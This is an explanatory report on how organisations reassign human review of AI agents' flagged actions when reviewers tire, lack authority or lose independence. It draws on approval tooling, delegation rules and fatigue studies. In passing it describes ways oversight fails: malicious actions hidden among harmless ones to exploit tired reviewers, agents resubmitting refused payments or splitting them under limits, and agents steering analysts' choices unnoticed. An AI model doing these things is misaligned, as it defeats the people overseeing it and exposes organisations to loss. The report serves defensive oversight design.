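# Reassigning review of an AI system's flagged actions when a human reviewer can no longer approve them

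## How a flagged action reaches a human reviewer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by operating other software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Code around the model, which the paper calls the harness, turns the model's output into operations such as running a command, paying an invoice or changing a customer's record. An organisation can also set the harness to pause the agent before certain operations until a person approves or refuses them.

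A *flagged action* is an action that an AI system has proposed and that a rule, a classifier or the system itself has marked for human review before it runs. The person who reviews it is the *reviewer*. A reviewer is *exhausted*, in a broad sense, when they no longer have the time, attention, authority or independence to make a valid decision. Someone else must then review the action, or it must wait, or the software must handle it without a human. No single field studies this problem under one name. Knowledge of it comes from work on the oversight of AI agents, on machine-learning methods that assign cases to a model or a person, on queues, and on delegation and accountability in organisations.

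AI agents commonly stop for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen had runtime approval, where the user approves or rejects single operations while the agent works. Sixteen let the user set boundaries in advance, such as permitted directories, and 14 accepted written rules. These feature counts don't measure how carefully anyone reviews.

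### From proposal to decision

An agent that handles a company's supplier invoices might read an invoice for $12,000 and propose to pay it. At this point the payment is only a structured request. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for software that checks agents' actions, such a request contains the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identities behind it, the history of the session and a timestamp. For the invoice, these include the payment tool, an instruction to send money, the amount and account, the employee the agent works for, and what the agent has read and done so far.

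Next, the system decides whether a person should see the request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which deny rules block some actions outright, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a human. The rules sort actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a mistake would do. A $12,000 transfer is neither forbidden nor trivial, so it goes to a human. How many actions reach a human depends on how finely the rules sort them. Coarse rules stop harmless actions along with dangerous ones, while very fine rules take a lot of work to maintain.

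Errico also proposes that the system weigh the history of the session. Deleting database records looks dangerous in isolation, but if the user has just asked the agent to clean up yesterday's test data, the system would allow the deletion or ask a person to confirm it, depending on how confident it is in its reading of the request. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which flags can also come from an agent or from the orchestrator, the software that coordinates several agents. An agent can ask for human input when it is uncertain, and the orchestrator can start a review because costs are accumulating or behaviour looks unusual. The agent's request goes to the orchestrator, which decides whether a person needs to see it.

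OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes how execution pauses for approval. Before a tool call runs, the toolkit evaluates the approval rule for that tool. If the rule requires approval and the toolkit has no decision yet, it records the call as pending instead of running it. At the end of the turn, the run stops and returns all its pending items. The developer's program approves or rejects them and resumes the run from its saved state. A developer can keep that state in a database, so a server doesn't have to keep running during a long wait.

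Under the scheme in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), another design proposal, the agent can do other tasks while an action awaits approval. It receives an identifier for the pending approval and an estimated wait, then a notification when the decision arrives.

Systems vary in what they show the reviewer. *Agent-First Tool API* has the system save a snapshot with the tool, the parameters, the people or accounts involved and a risk assessment. A sample program in OpenAI's guide shows only the agent's name, the tool and its arguments, followed by a yes-or-no prompt. In the invoice example, the arguments would be an amount and an account number, and the reviewer would not see the invoice itself. That might be enough for an experienced reviewer who has followed the agent all morning, but probably not for somebody who takes the case over from a colleague.

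If the reviewer approves, the payment runs. Under *Agent-First Tool API*, it runs from the saved snapshot, so its parameters cannot change between approval and execution. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the reason. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) defines a separate branch for when nobody answers, in which the system either terminates the action or keeps holding it, depending on the organisation's configuration. The *default outcome* is what the system does with an action that no reviewer has decided by its deadline.

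An action may still be blocked after a reviewer approves it. In *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, a human approval only updates the recorded state of the system, and the same policy check then evaluates the action again. If the company has forbidden payments to a supplier while one was awaiting review, approving that payment will not make it go through. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used framework for building agents, describes a re-check that can also override a refusal. A developer can attach a condition that decides which calls need review, and the framework evaluates the condition again on resuming. If review is no longer required, the tool runs and the framework ignores the reviewer's decision. LangChain therefore requires conditions that give the same result for the same call. A condition that depends on the time or on who is on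 duty would not meet this requirement.

The last step is to create a record. Errico's specification calls for a tamper-evident receipt that links the action, its context, the decision and the outcome, and identifies the human, service account and agent session involved.

### Review before and after execution

Some systems let an action run and have people review it later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers of actions. Routine, reversible actions run at once and leave a log entry for audit. Medium-risk actions trigger a notification and give the user a short window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. High-risk, irreversible or costly actions wait until the user approves, rejects or modifies them.

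A reviewer can check an action before or after it takes effect outside the system. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls the moment it takes effect the action commit, the last point at which anyone can stop an action without having to compensate for it. Refusing a payment before the bank receives the instruction causes some delay, but afterwards somebody has to ask for the money back. Errico notes that software can restore a soft-deleted record but cannot undo a sent email, a completed transfer or a data leak. Review after execution can still find errors and improve the rules without making an agent wait, but it comes too late to stop irreversible actions.

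The middle tier is formally review before execution, since the user can still cancel, but in practice it protects only if someone is watching during those 30 seconds. If the reviewer is absent, an action with only a notification runs anyway, while a blocking gate holds the action in a queue until another reviewer can assess it.

### Approving, refusing and editing

The simplest review is a yes-or-no decision. LangChain's framework lets the reviewer approve the call as it stands, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback, or respond directly when the agent's tool is simply a question to the user. Amazon Web Services' Bedrock Agents similarly distinguishes a plain confirmation from a return of control, in which a person changes parameters or adds context before the action goes ahead. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* contrasts yes-or-no approvals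 with a form in which reviewers supply structured input for later steps of the automated workflow.

Editing is more demanding for the reviewer, who becomes partly the author of the action. LangChain advises small edits, because a large change can lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once. An edit can also change whose approval the action needs. For example, a reviewer with a $5,000 limit might open a $4,800 payment, notice a missing item and correct the total to $5,300, which is over the limit. In the mode that LangChain recommends for new agents, the framework checks that an edit has the right form, but the company has to enforce any limit that depends on who is editing.

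One approval can also cover several actions. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer apply a decision to all later calls to the same tool in a run, even if the program saves and reloads the run. If a reviewer approves a payment tool this way and then leaves, the next reviewer will never see the later payments in that run.

### Who the reviewer is

The platforms' documentation explains in detail how to pause an action but says very little about who decides whether it goes ahead. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a four-step approval process, in which the third step is that "your application approves or rejects the pending items". The reviewer may be a person or a policy. The guide's sample program approves the cancellation of a customer's order with a line of code, without consulting anyone. That is a teaching example and hardly a recommendation, but it shows that the platform leaves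 the approval decision to the application.

LangChain's settings determine which tools pause, under what condition, and which of the four answers a reviewer can give. They have no field for the reviewer's name, role or spending limit. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents and automated workflows, does have a field for reviewers. According to Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop*, whoever builds the workflow must enter one or more email addresses in an "Assigned to" field. If there are several, the workflow uses the first response and does not process the rest. This is a crude assignment rule, because the quicker reviewer decides when two would disagree.

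Most of the design proposals separate an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it, a principle that *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* states directly. *Faramesh* explicitly leaves approval interfaces and escalation paths out of its scope. *Agent-First Tool API* sends each request to the approvers named in the tool's permission policy, but somebody has to write that policy.

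This division of labour seems reasonable, because a software vendor cannot know who in a company is authorised to spend $50,000. But the deploying organisation must then work out who takes over when the first reviewer can no longer approve actions, and the platform guides offer little help with that.

### Handing an action over

Suppose a company's agents raise 24 flagged actions an hour. A review takes 6 minutes on average, which makes 144 minutes of review work in every hour. Three reviewers are on duty, with 180 minutes between them. Ana and Ben may approve payments up to $5,000, and Carla may approve payments up to $50,000. (The company and its figures are hypothetical.)

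An *eligible reviewer* for an action is someone who has the authority and competence to decide on it and whom no rule excludes. All three would normally qualify for a $3,000 payment, but only Carla qualifies for the $12,000 invoice.

*Reassignment* moves an action to another reviewer who already has the authority to decide it. If Ana is busy and Ben takes over her review of a $3,000 payment, neither reviewer's authority changes.

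*Delegation*, by contrast, changes someone's powers without requiring any particular action to move to another reviewer. Carla might let Ben approve payments up to $20,000 until Friday. Tallam borrows the computer security principle that delegated authority should be a strict subset of the delegator's own. Under that principle, Ana could not give Ben the power to approve the $12,000 invoice, because she does not have it herself.

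*Escalation* moves an action to someone with more authority than the present reviewer, whereas reassignment can move it to someone with the same authority. If the $12,000 invoice reaches Ana by mistake, passing it to Carla brings it closer to a decision, but passing it to Ben does not. Writers on agents often use the word "escalation" more loosely. Tallam uses "escalate" for any hand-over to a higher authority, which may be a person, a more powerful agent or an outside workflow, and *Agent-Native Applications* uses it for the first hand-over from software to a human.

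Any hand-over also depends on the software correctly showing which requests are still open. LangChain warns that if a program submits several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time, so a colleague who takes over what looks like an unpaid invoice could pay it twice.

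Now Carla becomes unavailable, with the $12,000 invoice still waiting for her. That raises a number of questions:

1. Does it matter why she cannot decide? She may be away, overloaded, too tired to read properly, or a relative of the supplier.
2. Who, if anyone, may approve payments above $5,000 in her place, and who could give them that power?
3. When both Ana and Ben are eligible for an action, which of them should get it?
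4. How much extra work can the company fairly put on the two of them, and is it fair to suppliers if large payments wait longer than small ones?
5. How long will actions wait now that two people have to do the work of three?
6. What should the system do with a payment that reaches its deadline before any eligible reviewer is free?
7. If Carla had begun to check the invoice, Ben finished the job under delegated authority and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, who answers for it?

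## What it means for a reviewer's approval to be exhausted

The remedy depends on why Carla stopped deciding on the $12,000 invoice. If she is in a meeting until three o'clock, the invoice can wait for her. If the supplier is her brother, she has a conflict of interest and should not decide on it even when she is available.

Exhaustion concerns a particular reviewer and a particular action. A reviewer may be unable to decide on her brother's invoice but able to decide on the next one in the queue. Her approval is exhausted for an action when she can no longer give a *valid decision* on it, meaning one that she reaches by examining the action, that is within her authority, and in which she has no stake. An approval platform can record her answer and when she gave it, but not whether she read the request.

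### Four kinds of exhaustion

A reviewer has *no time left* when they cannot finish a proper review before the action's deadline. Carla may be away, or she may have 40 minutes of reviews ahead of a payment that is due in 30 minutes. This can easily happen with agents because they work faster than people answer. The business publication Inc. Russia reports that when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, studied its own staff, it found that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human reply. The company also estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half of their working time to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic's employees probably use agents more than most people do, so the shortage of review time may be milder elsewhere.

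*Worn attention* is harder to see. The reviewer has time, opens the request and answers it, but the answer no longer depends on what the request contains. A useful test is whether they would have refused the request if it had contained something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to the post, approving so many requests led people to stop paying close attention to them.

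Authority can expire or be used up. If Carla lets Ben approve larger payments until Friday, he cannot approve one on Saturday. If the company lets Ben approve at most $20,000 a day and he has already approved $18,500, he cannot approve a $3,000 payment, even though it is under his $5,000 limit for single payments.

An approval also covers only the action it was for, and software gets this wrong quite often. Claude Code has an optional classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and blocks the commands it judges dangerous. Anthropic examined dangerous commands that the classifier had let through and found that it had recognised the danger in most of them but had wrongly treated something the user had said or done as consent. One user had asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, which did not authorise it to overwrite the project's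 shared history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. A human who takes over from Carla could make the same mistake after seeing that she approved a payment to this supplier last week.

Finally, a reviewer can have *lost independence*. They may have requested the action, stand to gain from it or have already ruled on it. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that whoever oversees an agent should not also benefit when its output is approved. They also note that an agent's user is often its overseer. Taken strictly, the rule would disqualify nearly everyone who approves a programming agent's commands on their own computer. That seems too strict, because the approval there protects the user against an agent that has misunderstood them, and nobody else knows as well what they meant. In a company, the approval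 also protects the employer against the person who made the request. Ben can confirm that the agent has ordered the laptop he wanted, but somebody else has to approve the payment.

### Why waiting cures only a lack of time

Carla's meeting will end on its own, so if the deadline is after that, the invoice does not need another reviewer.

A reviewer needs rest to recover her attention, and delaying a payment does not by itself provide it. If a payment waits while Ana works through thirty others, she will be more tired when she reaches it than when it arrived. Someone has to take over her other reviews first. A long enough delay would include a night's sleep, but few payments can wait from two in the afternoon until the next morning.

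An expired delegation stays expired until someone with the power to renew it does so. A daily limit that resets at midnight is a small exception, because the company's rule renews the authority automatically. A conflict of interest, such as Carla's with a supplier who is her brother, does not go away.

Approval software mostly reacts to missing answers, by sending a reminder or applying a deadline. A missing answer is a fair sign that a reviewer has no time, but reviewers who lack attention, authority or independence may still answer promptly. Under the first-response rule in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a reviewer who has stopped reading the requests would often decide them before a careful colleague answered.

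### Reviewers who still answer

Suppose Ana approves 40 payments in ten minutes, or 15 seconds each, when a review normally takes six minutes. She is at her desk, has the authority to approve them and has no stake in any of them. If she is no longer reading them, her attention is exhausted and none of the 40 approvals is a valid decision, even if every payment turns out to be correct.

It is hard to tell when Ana has stopped reading the requests, because an experienced reviewer may recognise a routine payment in 15 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns instead of single quick answers: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the actions are more complicated, or a reviewer who disagrees with the agent less and less. They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's actions and giving a reviewer who misses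 them a break, other work or retraining. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people work towards it. If Ana learns that quick approvals attract attention, she can leave each request open for a few minutes before clicking.

A reviewer who has refused the same request twice poses a different problem. Suppose the agent proposes to pay $4,000 to a new supplier, and Ben refuses because there is no purchase order. The agent resubmits the payment, Ben refuses again, and the agent submits it a third time. Ben's two refusals don't by themselves mean that a colleague should review the third request.

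If Ben has refused a payment and nothing about it has changed, passing it to another reviewer would be a mistake. His decision was valid, and the agent could keep asking until somebody approved. If each reviewer independently refuses a bad payment nine times in ten, an agent that can try three reviewers will get it approved 27% of the time. If the agent has found the missing purchase order, the request is in effect a new action, and Ben can decide on it as well as anyone. He needs a replacement only when someone complains that his refusal was wrong, because he would then be judging his own decision.

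Anthropic treats repeated refusals as a signal in themselves. When the classifier blocks three of the agent's actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and consults the user. Ben's company could do something similar after his second refusal, by blocking further submissions and telling the employee the agent is working for.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and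 the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

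Even the testers who had just started missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. On these figures, replacing a reviewer who has seen 50 prompts with a fresh one would more than triple the chance of stopping a dangerous command. Rotating reviewers therefore seems worthwhile, but about five out of six dangerous commands would still get through.

Habit probably explains much of the rest. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are likely to be harmless, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure vigilance. It does suggest that people who approve nearly every command will still push back on larger proposals.

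The experiment has several limits. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post announcing that the classifier would become the default for most of its subscribers. Every tester worked alone, so the study did not measure teams or hand-overs between colleagues. It also did not measure people whose regular job is to review payments.

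The comparison between early and late prompts also needs caution, because each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Unless the experimenters randomized the command's position, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

The figures also make it hard to use planted errors to test whether a reviewer is tired. Testers missed the command about 95% of the time late in a session and about 83% of the time when fresh, so a company that sent everyone who missed one planted error on a break would send most of its fresh reviewers too. With 20 planted errors, a fresh tester would catch about three and a tired one about one, but those reviews would take two hours at six minutes each. Planted errors are more useful for showing that a review process isn't working at all, and for that a company can pool the results of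 many reviewers.

### Evidence from ordinary work

Data from ordinary Claude Code use suggest that many people deal with too many approval prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

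Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These sessions are closer to real work than the experiment, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may be working on different things.

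Evidence from other professions is older, and some of it is anecdotal. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical day's work was 50. We can't tell from one case how quickly accuracy falls, or whether it would have fallen at 80 cases. This is the main thing a company needs to know to decide when to relieve a reviewer, and so far researchers have mostly studied it with models.

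### Two models of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple formula for the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action at their l-th review:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is the number of reviews a person can do before their reliability declines. Up to that point they catch every problem. Each further review lowers their probability of catching a problem by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 98% at the 26th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

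One person who does 50 reviews has an average reliability of about 0.87. If two people do 25 each, both stay at 1. With 100 reviews, the average is about 0.56 for one person working alone and 0.87 for each of two people who split them equally. So in this model, sharing the work improves the decisions as well as the speed.

It also means that reviewers who cover for an absent colleague reach their 25th review sooner. With three reviewers on duty, each gets eight of the company's 24 flagged actions an hour and reaches the 25th review after a little over three hours. When Carla leaves, Ana and Ben have to work without a pause, at ten reviews an hour, and reach it after two and a half hours.

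Turan then used a simulation to study how many actions a system should send to its reviewer. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents and was deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan had labelled 42 of the actions as safe and 83 as dangerous to run without approval. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those at or above a threshold to one simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because it scored too low and ran automatically, or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second.

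| Reviews before reliability declines (C) | Share sent to the reviewer at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More human review made the simulated system less safe when C was 25. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of all actions let through 42%.

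An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time after only 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 26%, the attack began to work only after about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted that curve to real reviewers. The finding that reviewing everything is worse also depends on having only one reviewer. If five people shared the 125 actions, each would do 25 reviews and, according to the formula, nothing dangerous would get through. That result is plainly unrealistic. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but the fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of the planted commands. The curve's general shape is plausible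 and consistent with the experiment, but the percentages in the table are not a sound basis for staffing decisions.

Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate curve in FALCON, a method for learning to defer. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that decides whether a model or a human should handle each case. Their simulated human first improves and then tires. If n is the number of cases the person has handled so far, the formula for the warm-up is

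accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / p)²

where p is the number of cases at which the person is at their best. After that it becomes

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − m)))

where m marks the middle of the decline and k sets how steep it is. With the values from one of their examples and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 0.9, peaks at 1 after five cases, falls to about 0.85 by the 38th and is about 0.73 by the 60th.

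FALCON assigns each case based on the case itself and the person's workload, which grows only when the person handles a case. In training, the software is rewarded for each correct answer and penalized if the human's share of the cases leaves a set range. It therefore learns to reserve the periods when the person is most accurate for the cases where their help is most useful. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four sets of images, including tissue slides from the colon. For the same amount of human work, it was generally more accurate than four existing methods that treat human accuracy as constant. The humans in these tests were simulations whose accuracy followed the fatigue curve, which gave FALCON an advantage over methods that ignore fatigue.

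Whether reviewers need to warm up affects how often a company should reassign reviews. In Turan's model a replacement is at their best immediately, so the company should change reviewers as often as it can. If people need several cases to warm up, very frequent changes would lose some of their best work. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody recovers noticeably within a session and that everyone has recovered by the next one, as if after a night's sleep. If that is right, a tired reviewer who takes a short break should not return to reviewing payments that afternoon. But the researchers made this assumption to keep the model simple, and a company would do well to check it against its own reviewers.

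### Independence from the agent

Conflicts of interest usually involve money, relatives or a reviewer's own request. Working with an agent may also affect a person's independence, even when they have nothing to gain. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the common assumption that experts who hand their work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

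In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts a statistical task to do with Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate whether an advice programme for farms was working and then recommend whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end it. The task involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know that anyone had assigned it a preference.

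The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study, the analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Mediafax reports that 54% of the analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of this size. However, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that they could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the outcome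 largely through the earlier choices of method.

Most of the analysts seem not to have noticed the agent's influence on their choices. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking reviewers whether they have formed an independent view is therefore unlikely to help much.

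The study does not show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were reasonable each time. An analyst might sensibly accept a good argument on a close question, which is different from approving a command that deletes a database. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* reports that the experiment covered only one task and used agents deliberately set up to favour an option. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

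Still, the result matters for approvals that depend on judgement, such as whether an unusual invoice is reasonable. An employee who has spent an hour with the agent may have accepted its view of the supplier before the payment request appears. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Since so many of the analysts abandoned a stated preference, this may not stop reviewers from following the agent, but it would at least leave a record that they had changed their minds. A colleague who has not worked with the agent is probably more independent, provided they look at the invoice itself and not only the agent's summary, which would give them the same arguments in a shorter form.

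### Loss of reviewing skill

A rested, authorised and independent reviewer may still be unable to judge an action because they no longer know the work well enough. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents has this effect, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to step in. For example, someone who once entered every invoice by hand would know what a normal one from a given supplier looks like, but may no longer know after two years of approving an agent's entries.

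Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They add that poor review can also make the agents worse, because AI developers often train and evaluate their systems on users' reactions. If a tired reviewer approves anything with a confident summary, and the agent's developer counts the approval as a success, the next version may produce more confident summaries and fewer details that a reviewer could check.

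One objection is that people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act when it is already partway through a plan of many steps. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The first point is persuasive, but it shows that reviewing agents is hard, not that people get worse at it over time. Their evidence that people get worse comes partly from related activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and partly from developers' own accounts. This evidence makes the loss of skill a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show how fast it happens to someone who reviews an agent's payments or commands.

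This loss should be kept separate from worn attention, because neither waiting nor sleep will reverse it. A reviewer who has lost the competence to judge an action is no longer eligible to decide on it, even if their job title and spending limit are unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that they rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. At Carla's company, each reviewer could process some invoices by hand every month. Ana and Ben would have to do this too, because if all three have spent the same two years approving the same agent's work, they have probably lost the same skills, and reassigning an invoice among them will not bring in anyone who can spot what is wrong with it.

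## Who may decide in another reviewer's place

A company that wants to reassign Carla's work must first know who else may decide on it. For an action a at time t, the set of eligible reviewers is

E(a, t) = (A(a, t) ∩ K(a)) \ X(a)

A contains everyone with authority over an action of that type and size at that moment. K contains everyone competent to judge it. X contains everyone whom a rule excludes, such as the employee who requested the payment or a relative of the supplier. ∩ keeps only people in both A and K, and \ removes anyone in X.

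The formula does not account for whether reviewers are available. If three people are eligible but busy, the action can wait or the company can add staff. If nobody is eligible, waiting will not help, and someone has to change who holds authority.

Software can work out A from a list of spending limits. K is harder because a company is unlikely to have a record of who can still recognise a bad invoice, so it will often have to rely on job titles. Software may also lack the facts it needs to work out X, since a payment request names the supplier but not the reviewers' relatives. Reviewers therefore need a way to return an action without deciding on it, which LangChain's four possible answers do not include. Without it, Ana can only refuse a payment that reaches her by mistake, and the log will show a judgement she never made.

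Even an accurate list of permissions does not prove that a reviewer has authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it. The same problem can arise with human reviewers. Suppose an administrator raises Ben's limit to $20,000 in the software as a favour, although company policy lets only the finance director do so. The software would then count Ben as eligible to approve actions that the company has not authorised him to approve.

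### A $20,000 payment without Carla

Suppose Carla goes home ill at two o'clock. A $20,000 payment to a packaging supplier is waiting for her review and is due at five. Ana and Ben have time, know the supplier and have no stake in the payment, but neither may approve more than $5,000. The only other person with a high enough limit is the finance director, who may approve up to $200,000 but does not normally review agents' actions. The finance director is therefore the only eligible reviewer at work.

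Ana and Ben cannot solve the problem by both approving the $20,000 payment. Their $5,000 limits can't be added together, and would total only $10,000 if they could. A limit is the largest mistake the company will risk on one person's judgement. When two people approve the same payment, each of them judges the whole of it, and if the bank details are forged, the company loses the whole $20,000. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for combining the restrictions on several agents, in which the smaller of two budgets applies, so two $5,000 limits combine to $5,000.

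A company could still let two junior reviewers together approve up to $20,000, much as some firms require two signatures on a cheque. That would be a new rule with its own limit, so Ana and Ben could not create it themselves; someone with the power to set limits would have to adopt it.

The agent must not split the payment either, since four $5,000 requests would each fall within Ana's limit. Tallam criticises existing authorisation software for deciding each request independently, because a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to the total for an invoice, or for a supplier over some period.

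This remedy is incomplete because the software has to identify which requests belong together. A total per supplier would catch four payments to one account, but not four payments to separate accounts with the same owner. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps. The paper discusses aggregation in terms of how information flows through an agent, but split payments pose much the same difficulty.

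That leaves escalation to the finance director, or a delegation that somebody made before Carla went home. Carla could also delegate by phone if she feels well enough. Letting her choose her own replacement would be acceptable if she were ill, but not if she had a conflict of interest. If the supplier were her brother, she could pick the colleague least likely to ask questions, so the finance director should choose instead.

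### The rules of delegation

Researchers in access control, the study of who may do what in a computer system, worked out rules for delegation long before companies used AI agents. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2003) presents a model in which users who receive permissions through roles, such as "payment approver", can delegate those roles without involving a security officer each time. Each delegation rule names the role whose members may delegate, a condition the recipient must meet, and the maximum number of steps in a chain of delegations. *DW-RBAC* (Wainer, Kumar and Barthelmess, 2007) extends role-based access control to workflow systems, so that one user can delegate work to another and later revoke the delegation.

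A delegation should be as narrow as the absence allows. If Carla passed her whole role to Ben, he might also gain the power to add suppliers, which would let him invent one and pay it. She could instead delegate only the approval of payments up to $20,000 to suppliers already on file. Delegation doesn't make Ben competent to review payments, so the company might also require recipients to have a year's experience of doing so.

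A delegation also needs an expiry date, so that it ends even if everyone forgets about it. In a chain of delegations, Tallam counts only authority that hasn't expired. If Ben's authority ends on Friday and he passes it to Ana until Monday, hers ends on Friday too. Tallam traces this idea to macaroons, digital credentials whose conditions can only restrict the holder's authority.

The next rule concerns depth, or how many times people may pass the authority on. Carla knows how carefully Ben checks invoices, but she may not know whom Ben would choose. For most approvals, it seems right to let Ben use the authority but not pass it on. But if Ben falls ill too, someone above him has to act before the payment can go ahead. Tripathi and colleagues likewise set a maximum depth for calls from one agent to another and deny any action whose chain of calls exceeds it.

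Delegating to several people at once can multiply a budget. Suppose Carla may approve $60,000 a day, has $40,000 left, and gives both Ana and Ben authority over the remainder. Unless they draw on a common total, they could approve $80,000 between them. Tripathi and colleagues rule this out for agents by requiring that

amount kept + sum of amounts delegated ≤ amount remaining

Carla could give Ana $15,000 and Ben $25,000 and keep nothing for herself. The software has to reserve each amount in one indivisible step, or it could assign the same money to two simultaneous requests.

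Someone must also be able to revoke a delegation early. Zhang, Ahn and Chu distinguish delegations that only the person who granted them can revoke from those that other original members of the same role can also revoke. The narrower rule fails when the person who delegated is absent. If Ben starts approving payments without reading them while Carla is ill, the finance director must be able to withdraw his extra authority.

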